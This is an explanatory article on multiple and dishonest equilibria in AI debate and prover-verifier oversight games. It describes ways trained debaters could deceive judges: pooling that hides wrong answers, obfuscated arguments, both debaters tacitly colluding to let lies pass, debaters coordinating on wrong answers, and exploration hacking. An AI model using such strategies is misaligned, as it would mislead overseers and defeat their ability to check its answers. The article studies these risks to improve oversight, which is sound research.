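# Multiple and Dishonest Equilibria in AI Debate and Prover-Verifier Games

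## What is an oversight game, and what is an equilibrium of one?

An oversight game trains AI systems by having them send messages to a judge and rewarding them according to what the judge concludes. The two best-known designs are debate, where two systems argue before one judge, and the prover-verifier game, where one system tries to convince a checker that its answer is right. Both borrow from game theory, the mathematics of situations where each player's result depends on what the others do. The case for both rests on the claim that at equilibrium, when every player is doing as well as it can against the others, the systems are honest and the judge's verdicts are correct.

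Oversight games are meant to solve a problem with supervising AI. Developers commonly train a language model by having people or another model grade its answers, then adjusting it towards answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the grader is a model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how well a person can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others without being able to perform them, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In the hardest cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to find even when given an explanation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as summaries of very long documents, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values. A grader who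 misses an error in these tasks rewards it, so the model learns to make errors that the grader misses.

### Debate and the prover-verifier game

Irving and colleagues proposed having a second AI system look for the flaws. In their game, both systems, Alice and Bob, see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each system only towards winning.

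"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters answering the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge considers only the one line of argument that two strong opponents have picked out, rather than everything that could be said about every destination.

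Counting the primes below some enormous number is a cleaner example. The judge has time to test a single number for primality, but not to test them all. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. They keep splitting the disputed half this way until only a single number is left, which the judge tests. Alice can therefore win only by opening with the true count. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect players, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though perhaps only in an astronomical amount of time. A judge who just checks one system's answers can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are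 quick to verify once found.

All of this assumes perfect play and a judge who never errs. With real judges and models, the proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

A prover-verifier game has only one system, the prover, and one checker, the verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the game for decision problems, such as yes-or-no questions. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. If the correct answer is yes, both are rewarded for the same answer, so the prover has a reason to make its evidence easy to check. Otherwise the prover is an adversary, and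 the verifier has to learn which evidence to distrust.

In one test by Anil and colleagues, a verifier had to decide whether a small image of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. It could see only part of the image, and the prover chose which part. After training, the prover sent the coordinates of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise those of the most convincing patch it could find. The verifier checked that spot and accepted only real pluses. Anil and colleagues also trained a verifier alongside a prover that always cooperated. When they later paired that verifier with a hostile prover, it accepted every false case.

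Designers want a verifier that is complete and sound, two terms from the theory of proofs. A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. Neither property is enough alone, since a verifier that always answers yes is complete and one that always answers no is sound.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the game to language models solving grade-school math problems. One model plays both a "helpful" prover, which is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover, which is rewarded for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier is a smaller model, in the hope that people will also be able to check the solutions a small model can check. In a later variant, described in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled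 Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and another turns the solution into a checkable proof.

The designs also differ in whether the judge changes. Kirchner and colleagues use a learned judge, which trains in alternation with the prover, while Kenton and colleagues use a fixed one. In the basic version of their debate, Alice solves a math problem and Bob criticises her solution. A weaker model with fixed weights then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, she scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25. A hand-written checking program is also a fixed judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites Self-Proving Models, which must get such a program to accept each answer they give. A learned judge is a player in the full sense because its strategy shifts in response to the others, whereas a fixed judge is closer to being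 part of the rules.

### Equilibria and messages

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Everybody driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everybody driving on the left. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, fixes its strategy first, anticipating the other player's best response. A teacher who announces the marking scheme before the students start to write is a leader.

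A game's equilibria depend a good deal on what messages the players can send. Cheap talk consists of messages that the listener cannot check and that do not themselves reduce the sender's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm, Rayco, that wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability, and Rayco starts out thinking high and low are equally likely. If Sally also wants the job that suits her, she can tell Rayco her ability and Rayco can believe her.

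The same game has another equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores whatever Sally says. Her messages then have no effect, so she may as well send ones unrelated to her ability, which Rayco is right to ignore. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers, Rayco gains 1 from an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from a less able Sally in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. Without information about her ability, Rayco always offers the undemanding job, which brings it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium like this, called a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them.

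Now suppose that Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability. She would then make the same claim whether she was able or not, so Rayco could learn nothing from it. A prover that always wants a yes is in the same position. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, states that every equilibrium is uninformative when the sender has only words to offer and always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions.

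A prover can do better than Sally only because it may be able to offer evidence as well as claims. Economists call information verifiable, or "hard", when the messages a sender can send depend on the truth. A diploma is hard information because only a graduate can produce one, whereas anyone can claim to have a degree.

Two more terms describe what the listener can infer. An equilibrium is separating if senders in different situations send different messages, and pooling if they all send the same one. *Lecture 3* of the same course (Wolitzky, 2024) works through the standard example, education as a signal of ability, assuming that schooling is easier for able workers. If only the able get a degree, the equilibrium is separating, and employers can tell the two groups apart. If everyone gets the same schooling, the equilibrium is pooling, and employers pay everyone a wage based on average ability.

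### The proof game

For example, suppose a prover presents an answer that is right with probability 0.6. The prover knows whether the answer is right and wants the judge to accept it either way. If the answer is right, the prover can attach a proof that the judge can check, but no such proof exists for a wrong answer. The judge scores 1 for a correct verdict (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one) and 0 otherwise.

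The prover's only real choice is what to do with right answers, because it has nothing to attach to wrong ones. Two plans for the prover and two rules for the judge give four combinations:

| | Judge accepts only answers with proofs | Judge accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Prover attaches a proof to every right answer** | Judge correct 100%, prover accepted 60% | Judge correct 60%, prover accepted 100% |
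| **Prover never attaches a proof** | Judge correct 40%, prover accepted 0% | Judge correct 60%, prover accepted 100% |

The top left cell is a separating equilibrium. The prover includes a proof exactly when its answer is right, and the judge gets every case right. The prover can't gain by changing its strategy, because leaving the proof off a right answer would turn certain acceptance into certain rejection, and with a wrong answer it has no other move. The judge can't gain by changing its rule, because it already has the highest possible score.

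The bottom right cell is also an equilibrium, and it is pooling. The prover never sends a proof, so every answer looks the same to the judge. The judge accepts them all and is correct 60% of the time. If it rejected them all, it would be correct 40% of the time, and requiring proofs would have the same result because the prover sends none. The prover gains nothing by adding a proof because the judge already accepts every answer. This is true even if the judge would also accept an answer that came with a proof.

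The remaining two cells are not equilibria. If the prover supplies proofs and the judge accepts everything, the judge does better by switching to the proof-only rule. If the judge requires proofs and the prover supplies none, the prover does better by supplying them.

The judge prefers the separating equilibrium, where it is right every time, while the prover prefers the pooling one, where its wrong answers are accepted along with the right ones. The pooling outcome can also survive if the prover attaches proofs to some of its right answers, perhaps by accident. If it does so for a third of them, the answers without proofs are right and wrong in equal numbers (0.4 of all cases each), so the judge still does no worse by accepting them. The judge does better by rejecting them only if the share is above one third.

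Anil and colleagues found the same difficulty in their own game. When prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a verifier that ignores the prover completely is part of a Nash equilibrium. They call this a coordination problem, because neither side can adopt a system of proof and checking by itself. (A judge that moves first can announce the proof-only rule and leave the prover to respond with proofs, which is the Stackelberg outcome of the proof game.)

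### From equilibrium to training

A developer could correctly prove that honest proof and careful checking form an equilibrium of the proof game, then train a prover and a judge in that game and get a judge that is wrong 40% of the time. The theorem would still be true, because it applies to players who are already at the honest equilibrium, and training starts somewhere else.

Irving and colleagues recognize this and list two separate hopes. They hope that in all Nash equilibria of debate both systems try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that some version of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, can find an approximate equilibrium and stay near it. If every equilibrium were honest, it would not matter which one training found. Where only some are, as in the proof game, we need a further argument about which one training reaches.

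In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), make the same separation in more detail. They set out the argument a company might one day give that a research agent trained by debate is safe. One claim in it is that any approximate equilibrium of the game has a low error rate. A separate claim is that training has reached such an equilibrium. For that to be true, efficient models that play it must exist, training must have settled, and the point where it settled must be an equilibrium against all changes of strategy, including large ones. They offer little support for the last condition. They guess that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn it more reward, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

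The pooling outcome of the proof game would pass all of those tests of training, because the prover is passing up no reward and neither player would gain from any change of strategy, however large. It would fail only the claim about error rates. That claim therefore has to hold for every equilibrium training might find, and Buhl and colleagues word it that way.

There is less theory about training. Kirchner and colleagues have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, so they look for an approximate local one. AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, which covers debate among other proposals, still lists as an open question how varied and stable the equilibria are when an AI system chooses what to reveal.

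## When does an oversight game have more than one equilibrium?

A debate can have many equilibria, but if the judge is fixed and the debaters' payoffs are exactly opposed, each debater's expected score is the same at all of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate as a game of this kind. A fixed procedure takes the exchange and returns a number between -1 and 1. One debater, Alice, receives that number, and the other, Bob, receives its negative. If the judge learns, or the payoffs are not exactly opposed, different equilibria can give different scores.

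### Opposed debaters and a fixed judge

Suppose a debate of this kind has two equilibria. Alice plays A1 and Bob plays B1 in one, and they play A2 and B2 in the other. Write S(A1, B1) for Alice's expected score when A1 meets B1. Alice wants S to be high and Bob wants it to be low, and at an equilibrium neither gains by switching alone. That gives four comparisons:

- When Bob plays B1, Alice can't gain by switching from A1 to A2, so S(A1, B1) is at least S(A2, B1).
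- When Alice plays A2, Bob can't gain by switching from B2 to B1, so S(A2, B1) is at least S(A2, B2).
- When Bob plays B2, Alice can't gain by switching from A2 to A1, so S(A2, B2) is at least S(A1, B2).
- When Alice plays A1, Bob can't gain by switching from B1 to B2, so S(A1, B2) is at least S(A1, B1).

The chain ends at the score it started from, so all four scores are equal.

The strategies are therefore interchangeable. If Alice plays A1 and Bob plays B2, Alice gets S(A2, B2), the highest score she can get against B2. This equals S(A1, B1), the lowest score Bob can hold her to when she plays A1. Neither player can gain by switching, so this pair is also an equilibrium. If a developer ran debate training twice and reached an equilibrium both times, they could pair Alice from one run with Bob from the other and still have an equilibrium.

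Neither property holds in general outside zero-sum games, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* A standard example is a couple who want to spend the evening together, though one prefers opera and the other football. If they meet at either event, the one who prefers it gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different places, both get 0. Both meetings are equilibria, but each person's payoff depends on which one they reach, and if each follows a different equilibrium, they end up apart. In a third equilibrium, both randomize and each gets two thirds on average. Someone who knows only that these players reached a Nash equilibrium can't tell whether they are doing well.

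### What equal scores leave open

Two equilibria with the same score can have different answers. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip if the coin stays hidden. Suppose Alice announces heads or tails, Bob disputes it, and the judge, who has no evidence, gives each side half the credit. Alice gets the same credit whether she announces the true result, the false one or a random one, so all three policies are equilibrium play. Likewise, if no debate would let the judge tell two answers to a question apart, either can be the equilibrium answer.

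Sometimes an argument exists that would let the judge separate the true answer from the false one, but the debaters can't find it. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, so he knows that Alice has lied about at least one range. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption is secure only if that is infeasible. He can only guess, and Alice wins if he guesses wrong. She could also have won honestly, by answering "not prime" and showing the steps of the fast test. For these debaters, the true and false answers score almost the same, though a debater with unlimited computing power would expose the lie at once.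 This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a false argument has a flaw that neither side can locate.

Time limits have a similar effect. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study debates in which each statement reveals one elementary feature of the world. These debates favour the truth if there is time for every relevant argument. If there isn't, debaters can gain on some questions by stalling, confusing the judge or playing on the judge's biases. Kovařík and Carey also found that debates are approximately truthful well before every argument has been made if the arguments are statistically independent pieces of evidence, or if there is a known limit on how much each argument can matter.

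A debater who is bound to lose has no particular reason to be honest. In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting debate, Bob has no winning reply once Alice has stated the true count. Every reply then earns him the same payoff, so he can give a false one in equilibrium as well as a true one. The verdict is still right, but a zero-sum game alone doesn't guarantee Irving and colleagues' larger hope that both debaters are truthful in every equilibrium.

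### A learned judge can stop listening

A learned judge is an additional player whose goal is to be correct, so its interests are not opposed to anyone's. For any fixed judging rule, the debaters still have a single equilibrium score, but the judge's rule can now differ between equilibria.

With cheap talk, there is always an equilibrium in which the judge ignores the debaters.

First, suppose the judge gives the same verdict whatever it hears. The sender's payoff then doesn't depend on its message, so it loses nothing by picking messages at random, without regard to what it knows.

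Second, suppose the sender picks its messages at random. Each message is then as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, hearing one changes neither the judge's probabilities nor the best verdict, so the judge loses nothing by ignoring the sender. Each side is doing as well as it can against the other, so this is an equilibrium.

In the proof, the sender chooses at random from all the available messages so that the judge never receives an unexpected one. If the sender instead repeated a single message, the proof would also have to specify how the judge interprets the others. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) does this by having the judge treat a message the sender never uses like one the sender does use.

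The same reasoning applies with two debaters, since an ignored debater gains nothing from a better argument. It applies even when some messages can be checked, as in the pooling outcome of the proof game.

Babbling is still an equilibrium even if everyone wants the same thing, as Sally and Rayco did when she wanted the job that suited her. Garrido-Merchán adds that such games have more than one informative equilibrium, because two signals can swap meanings. He concludes that a training run that ends with an unused channel has converged to an equilibrium of the game, but the wrong one. A wider channel or a better optimiser would not fix that.

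Babichenko and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a cheap-talk game has an equilibrium that gives the receiver more than babbling does, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. The difficulty comes from games with many states and many possible verdicts. When the receiver has only two verdicts, such as accept and reject, they give a fast method for finding the sender's best equilibrium.

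### Between babbling and the whole truth

A game can also have several equilibria that differ in how much the judge learns. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its best-known version, the sender knows a number θ, such as the quality of a piece of work, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender gives the judge a message, and the judge makes an estimate y of θ. The judge's loss is (y − θ)², so it wants to be accurate. The sender's loss is (y − θ − b)², so it wants the estimate to be higher than θ by a fixed amount b, the bias.

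In equilibrium, the sender can say which of several intervals θ falls in, but can't report θ exactly, because if the judge believed every exact report, the sender would add b to each one. Intervals make small exaggerations impossible. To get a higher estimate, the sender would have to claim the next interval up, and for most values of θ that would push the estimate higher than even the sender wants.

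If the judge knows only that θ lies in some interval, its best guess is the midpoint. A sender whose θ is exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between them, because otherwise senders just to one side of the boundary would want to switch. The boundary sender's ideal estimate, θ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, which works out to each interval being 4b longer than the one below it.

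Suppose there are N intervals and the lowest has length L. Their lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on, and must add up to 1:

NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

L must be positive, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only when 2N(N − 1)b < 1. In that case, the equation gives L, which determines every boundary.

For b = 0.05, the left-hand side of that condition is 0.2 for two intervals, 0.6 for three and 1.2 for four. The game therefore has equilibria with one, two and three intervals and none with more:

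| Intervals | Cut-offs | Judge's estimates | Judge's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

The one-interval equilibrium is babbling. With two intervals, a sender at the cut-off of 0.4 wants an estimate of 0.45, which is 0.25 away from both 0.2 and 0.7.

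Both players do better on average with more intervals. Crawford and Sobel prove, under somewhat broader assumptions, that before the sender learns θ, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Once the sender knows θ, it may prefer an equilibrium with fewer. If θ is 0.5, for example, the sender wants the judge to estimate 0.55. The judge's estimate is 0.5 under babbling and 0.73 in the three-interval equilibrium, so this sender prefers babbling.

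If b is 0.25 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium. Lowering b makes the best equilibrium more informative but doesn't remove the others. At b = 0.01 the game has seven equilibria, with one to seven intervals. Better alignment between sender and judge therefore improves the best possible result but also increases the number of worse results at which the two could settle. The model doesn't determine which of them a learning process would reach.

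The pattern extends beyond uniform states and squared losses. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the general theorem that each game of this type has a maximum number of intervals, and that an equilibrium exists for that number and every smaller one. Crawford and Sobel's original proof contained mistakes, but Kono and Kandori (2021) supplied a correct one.

Adding noise to the channel can help the players, but it also creates more equilibria. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies a channel that, with some probability, replaces the sender's message with a random one. In the uniform case, a small enough amount of noise allows an equilibrium that improves on the noiseless ones for almost every level of bias. But noise also generally produces a continuum of equilibria with different outcomes, even for a fixed number of intervals.

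### Conditions that create multiplicity

An oversight game can have equilibria with different answers or verdicts under any of these conditions:

- A fixed judge scores two answers the same after the best debate that the debaters can manage.
- The judge learns alongside the systems it judges.
- The debaters' payoffs are not exactly opposed.
- The judge's reading of a message depends on what it expects the sender to do.

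Payoffs stop being exactly opposed when debaters can win together, or when they care about the verdict itself. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a game with both features. Several AI debaters know which of two answers is right. They commit to answers in turn, and each sees the earlier answers before committing. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. Otherwise each debater presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds, and the human chooses the answer with more support. Evidence for the right answer is slightly more persuasive. One randomly picked debater on the winning side scores 1. Every debater also slightly prefers the human to be wrong.

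Sornwanee proves that, in equilibrium, an even number of debaters will all give the right answer and an odd number will all give the wrong one. With two debaters, the right answer wins any disagreement because its evidence is slightly stronger. A first debater who lied would lose to a truthful second one, so both tell the truth. With three debaters, a majority of two outweighs that small advantage. If the first two disagree, the third decides who wins, and it chooses the wrong answer because it slightly prefers an error. The second debater foresees this and gives the wrong answer even if the first gave the right one. The first therefore gives the wrong answer too.

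These results assume subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each debater to respond sensibly at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. A game can have more Nash equilibria than subgame perfect ones. Suppose all three debaters give the right answer regardless of what the others have said. None gains by dissenting, because the other two would outweigh it. The same is true if all three always give the wrong answer. So this game has both an honest and a dishonest Nash equilibrium, even though the human follows a fixed rule.

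The human judge in Sornwanee's model adds up the evidence without considering why a debater chose to present it. A judge who does consider this can create multiple equilibria without any training. In the proof game, a judge rejects a bare answer if they expect proofs and accepts it if they don't, and either expectation can be self-fulfilling. A human judge who has read many debates will probably form such expectations. The judge's level of trust in the debaters can also change which strategies are in equilibrium.

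### Which arguments need every equilibrium to be honest?

The AISI safety case needs every equilibrium of the game to be honest. Pfau asks for the same in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the institute's plans.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set the same standard for a debate protocol and prove that prover-estimator debate meets a version of it. In this protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is wrong, and the debate continues there. The proof combines two bounds. First, an honest Alice can guarantee herself a score of c on nearly all questions. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average score to about c times the share of questions she answers correctly. If Alice is right 80% of the time, she therefore scores at most about 0.8c against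 a good Bob. She could score more by being honest, so she is not at an equilibrium.

This covers every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. But it requires that Alice can answer the subclaims and that small errors in the subclaims rarely overturn the main claim.

Other results, such as Irving and colleagues' PSPACE theorem, establish only that a winning honest strategy exists. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) likewise guarantees that an honest strategy with modest computation can succeed even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. When payoffs are opposed and the judge is fixed, all equilibria have the same score, so if Alice can guarantee a win by telling the truth, she must win at every equilibrium. A lie can be part of an equilibrium only if it also wins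 for certain against Bob's best reply.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes honesty a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other side does. In its protocol, Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but she also states which are true. Suppose the claim is that most papers in a field support some assumption, and Alice says two thirds of them do. If most papers in the field don't, at least a quarter of those she counts as support must be misdescribed, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of those at random, even if he doesn't know where the errors are. If Alice instead claims 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the result, so Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

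Alice always wins this debate if she is honest and can find a suitable breakdown, but if her answer is false, Bob always has some chance of winning. By the equal-score property, no exact equilibrium then contains a false answer. Bob's chance may be small, though. With a 1 in 4 chance at each of five levels, he is guaranteed only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so training that stopped slightly short of the best possible score might leave the lie in place. Bob would need about 4,700 debates on the same question to have a 99% chance of catching it.

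Li and colleagues observe that all the earlier theory treats human judgment as a black box that debaters can only query. In these models, the judge gives the same verdict on the same question however the debaters play. The judge may not be fixed in this way in actual training. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. If the predictor matched the human on every possible debate, the game would be unchanged. But a predictor trained on the debaters' current exchanges isn't trained on arguments that neither side is making. It could misjudge those arguments, so a debater who switched to one might lose even if it would have convinced the human.

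## Can both debaters be dishonest in equilibrium?

Both debaters can be dishonest in equilibrium if neither expects to gain by exposing the other. The judge may give no credit for exposing a lie, or a debater may expect to lose more from the opponent's reply than they would gain from the exposure. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, described both problems in 2020.

### A judge who trusts too much or too little

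In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Demski (2020) uses the example of adding up a long list of numbers when the judge can add only two at a time. Ideally, as in the prime-counting debate, the debaters keep splitting the disputed part of the list until a single pair remains, and the judge adds that pair.

But suppose the judge simply picks whichever answer seems more likely after hearing both sides, and training has gone well, so Alice, who answers first, nearly always gives the true total, and Bob, who has to give a different one, is nearly always wrong. A judge who knows this will believe Alice and treat Bob's criticisms as probable lies. Even if Bob shows that one of her sums is false, the judge may dismiss it as a slip that doesn't affect the total. The judge then neither rewards Bob for catching errors nor penalizes Alice for making them.

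A judge who trusts neither debater learns almost nothing about the total when a debater splits the list. If the list has 1,024 numbers, it takes nine splits to reach a pair. The judge has then checked the sum of two numbers and heard unsupported claims about the other 1,022. Splitting the list therefore doesn't make the judge more likely to believe the debater, and it gives the opponent more claims to attack. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but he had seen no argument for it.

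He also considered a rule under which the first debater to say something visibly false loses. If neither does, the judge picks the likelier answer. Alice says the total is 92 and refuses to explain. Bob says it is 91, with 50 from the first half and 41 from the second. The judge can't check either half, and Alice is usually right, so she wins. Hiding who spoke first would take away her advantage, but the judge still couldn't check Bob's halves.

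The judge is reasoning sensibly in each case. A breakdown into parts is good evidence only if opponents challenge false parts, and they have a reason to do that only if the judge takes breakdowns and challenges seriously. If opponents don't challenge false parts and the judge discounts both breakdowns and challenges, no debater or judge can fix this alone, as in the pooling outcome of the proof game.

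### Counting unchallenged statements as defensible

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied to Demski with a rule for the judge. If a debate has N + 1 steps left and neither debater challenges the other's statements, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended each statement in a debate of N steps. With no steps left, the judge makes a best guess. If a debater does challenge a statement, the remaining steps go to that statement alone. Under OpenAI's rules at the end of 2019, the outcome of this narrower debate decided the whole contest.

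Under this rule, Alice can't win by saying 92 and then saying nothing. If she leaves Bob's 50 and 41 unchallenged, the judge treats both as defensible, adds them up and declares Bob the winner. If she challenges the 50, they debate half the list with one fewer step. The judge no longer needs a view on which debater tends to be honest, which makes the judge more like a fixed one.

Christiano accepted that the assumption is false early in training, when a statement may go unchallenged because the opponent hasn't yet learned to see what is wrong with it. He expected opponents to learn this eventually, after which only honest justifications would hold up. But even at the end of training, a lack of challenges shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by challenging. If two conflicting answers can both be defended in the time available, what the judge should conclude is, in his words,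 "basically the open research question".

The rule therefore requires the judge to assume that answers are honest before training has made most of them honest. Demski disliked this and wanted a judge who could give an honest opinion throughout training.

He also pointed out that Bob may not engage with Alice's breakdown at all. If asked for 2 + 2, Bob could say 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and the answer must be one less. He could then defend 2 + 3 = 6 by claiming that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on without end. A debate of limited length might never reach anything the judge can check. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who argued with Demski at length about both problems, answered that the rules could make each side attack the other's argument, or could explore both arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

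Li and colleagues build such a restriction into their protocol, where Bob can attack Alice's breakdown but can't start a rival argument. The human rules only on the last subclaim, so they never have to decide how far to trust the others. Li and colleagues also prove that, for the problems their protocol covers, no other protocol that can access human judgment only through queries can find flaws in substantially fewer attempts.

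### Paying debaters to concede

Demski's other argument is about how to score the debaters. In an ordinary debate, where the judge picks a winner at the end, a losing debater risks nothing by adding more lies. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (Demski, 2020) proposes scoring each statement separately so that conceding becomes the better choice. A debater who convincingly refutes the previous statement gains 1, and the debater who made that statement loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0. The debate may end at random after any turn.

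In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so Bob gains 1 and Alice loses 2. Alice replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, so she gains 1 and Bob loses 2. Bob concedes, and both finish on −1. Each refutation lowers their combined score by 1, so that score is highest when nobody refutes anything.

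The scheme assumes that every bad argument has a flaw that a debater can explain to the judge. Suppose Bob is honest, so he refutes false statements and concedes to true ones. The debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn. If Alice makes a false rebuttal, she gains 1 and then has a 90% chance of losing 2, for an expected score of −0.8, so she does better by conceding. The same reasoning applies to Bob if Alice is honest, so honesty on both sides is an equilibrium.

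This is why the penalty for being refuted has to be 2. If it were only 1, a false rebuttal would have an expected value of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and Alice would make one in the hope that the debate ended before her opponent could reply. With a penalty of 2, lying to an honest opponent has a negative expected value as long as the debate is more likely than not to continue.

### When false rebuttals convince the judge

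A true statement may also have a rebuttal that is false but convincing. For example, a debater can respond to any long argument by claiming that some step must be wrong, though they can't say which. An honest debater may have no better reply to an obfuscated argument, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (Shah, 2021) reports that Beth Barnes and colleagues found several such obfuscated arguments in debates about physics problems.

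If convincing false rebuttals exist, honesty is still an equilibrium in Demski's game, because an honest opponent never uses them, but there are now other equilibria too. Suppose Alice would rebut anything Bob said, whether or not it was true, and Bob always concedes. If Bob exposed a lie, he would gain 1 and then have a 90% chance of losing 2, so he does better to concede. Alice loses nothing by being ready to rebut, because Bob never challenges her. An unchallenged opening scores 0 whether it is true or false, so she has no incentive to open with a true answer.

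Demski compares this game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two players who each gain by harming the other but do better if both refrain. If both debaters chose at the same moment whether to attack, the payoffs in one round would be as follows, with Alice's first:

| | Bob stays silent | Bob attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Alice attacks** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

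In a single round, each debater does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, both can stay silent if each expects that one attack would set off attacks in every later round. The attacker would gain 1 now and lose 1 in each later round, so attacking isn't worth it if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. Economists usually count such restraint as a success, but here it means that each debater lets the other's lies pass.

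In the actual game, debaters take turns and can resign at any time. A debater who doubts that the opponent is honest has good reason to resign at once, before the losses of 2 accumulate.

### The odds at which a challenge pays

In most real cases, convincing false rebuttals are probably available sometimes but not always. Suppose Alice has lied. Bob has a probability a of convincing the judge of this, and a probability b of losing 2 to a false rebuttal from Alice. Ignoring the chance that the debate ends first, his expected gain from a challenge is a − 2b, so he should challenge her only if a is more than twice b. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, he expects to gain 0.2. If b rises to 0.5, he expects to lose 0.2 and should not challenge her.

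The same odds discourage false refutations of true statements. If Alice has told the truth, Bob needs a false refutation, which might convince the judge 30% of the time and draw a successful reply 25% of the time. He would expect to lose 0.2 by trying it. Demski concluded that the scheme tends towards honesty if lying is more than twice as hard as telling the truth. A general guarantee would require a demanding condition, that even the easiest lie be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation.

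The odds also depend on how debaters already behave. If few of them risk false rebuttals, b is low, so challenges are worthwhile and lying becomes even less attractive. But lying is safe if few debaters challenge lies. So the same payoffs could move training toward honesty or toward lying, depending on where it starts.

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), which models debate as a problem of cooperation, often finds many equilibria for the same settings. The length of the debate, how often debaters make errors and whether they care about the truth heavily affect which equilibria exist. The main analysis assumes that a planner steers the debaters to whichever equilibrium best serves the truth, which someone training a debate system can't assume.

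### The case for strictly opposed payoffs

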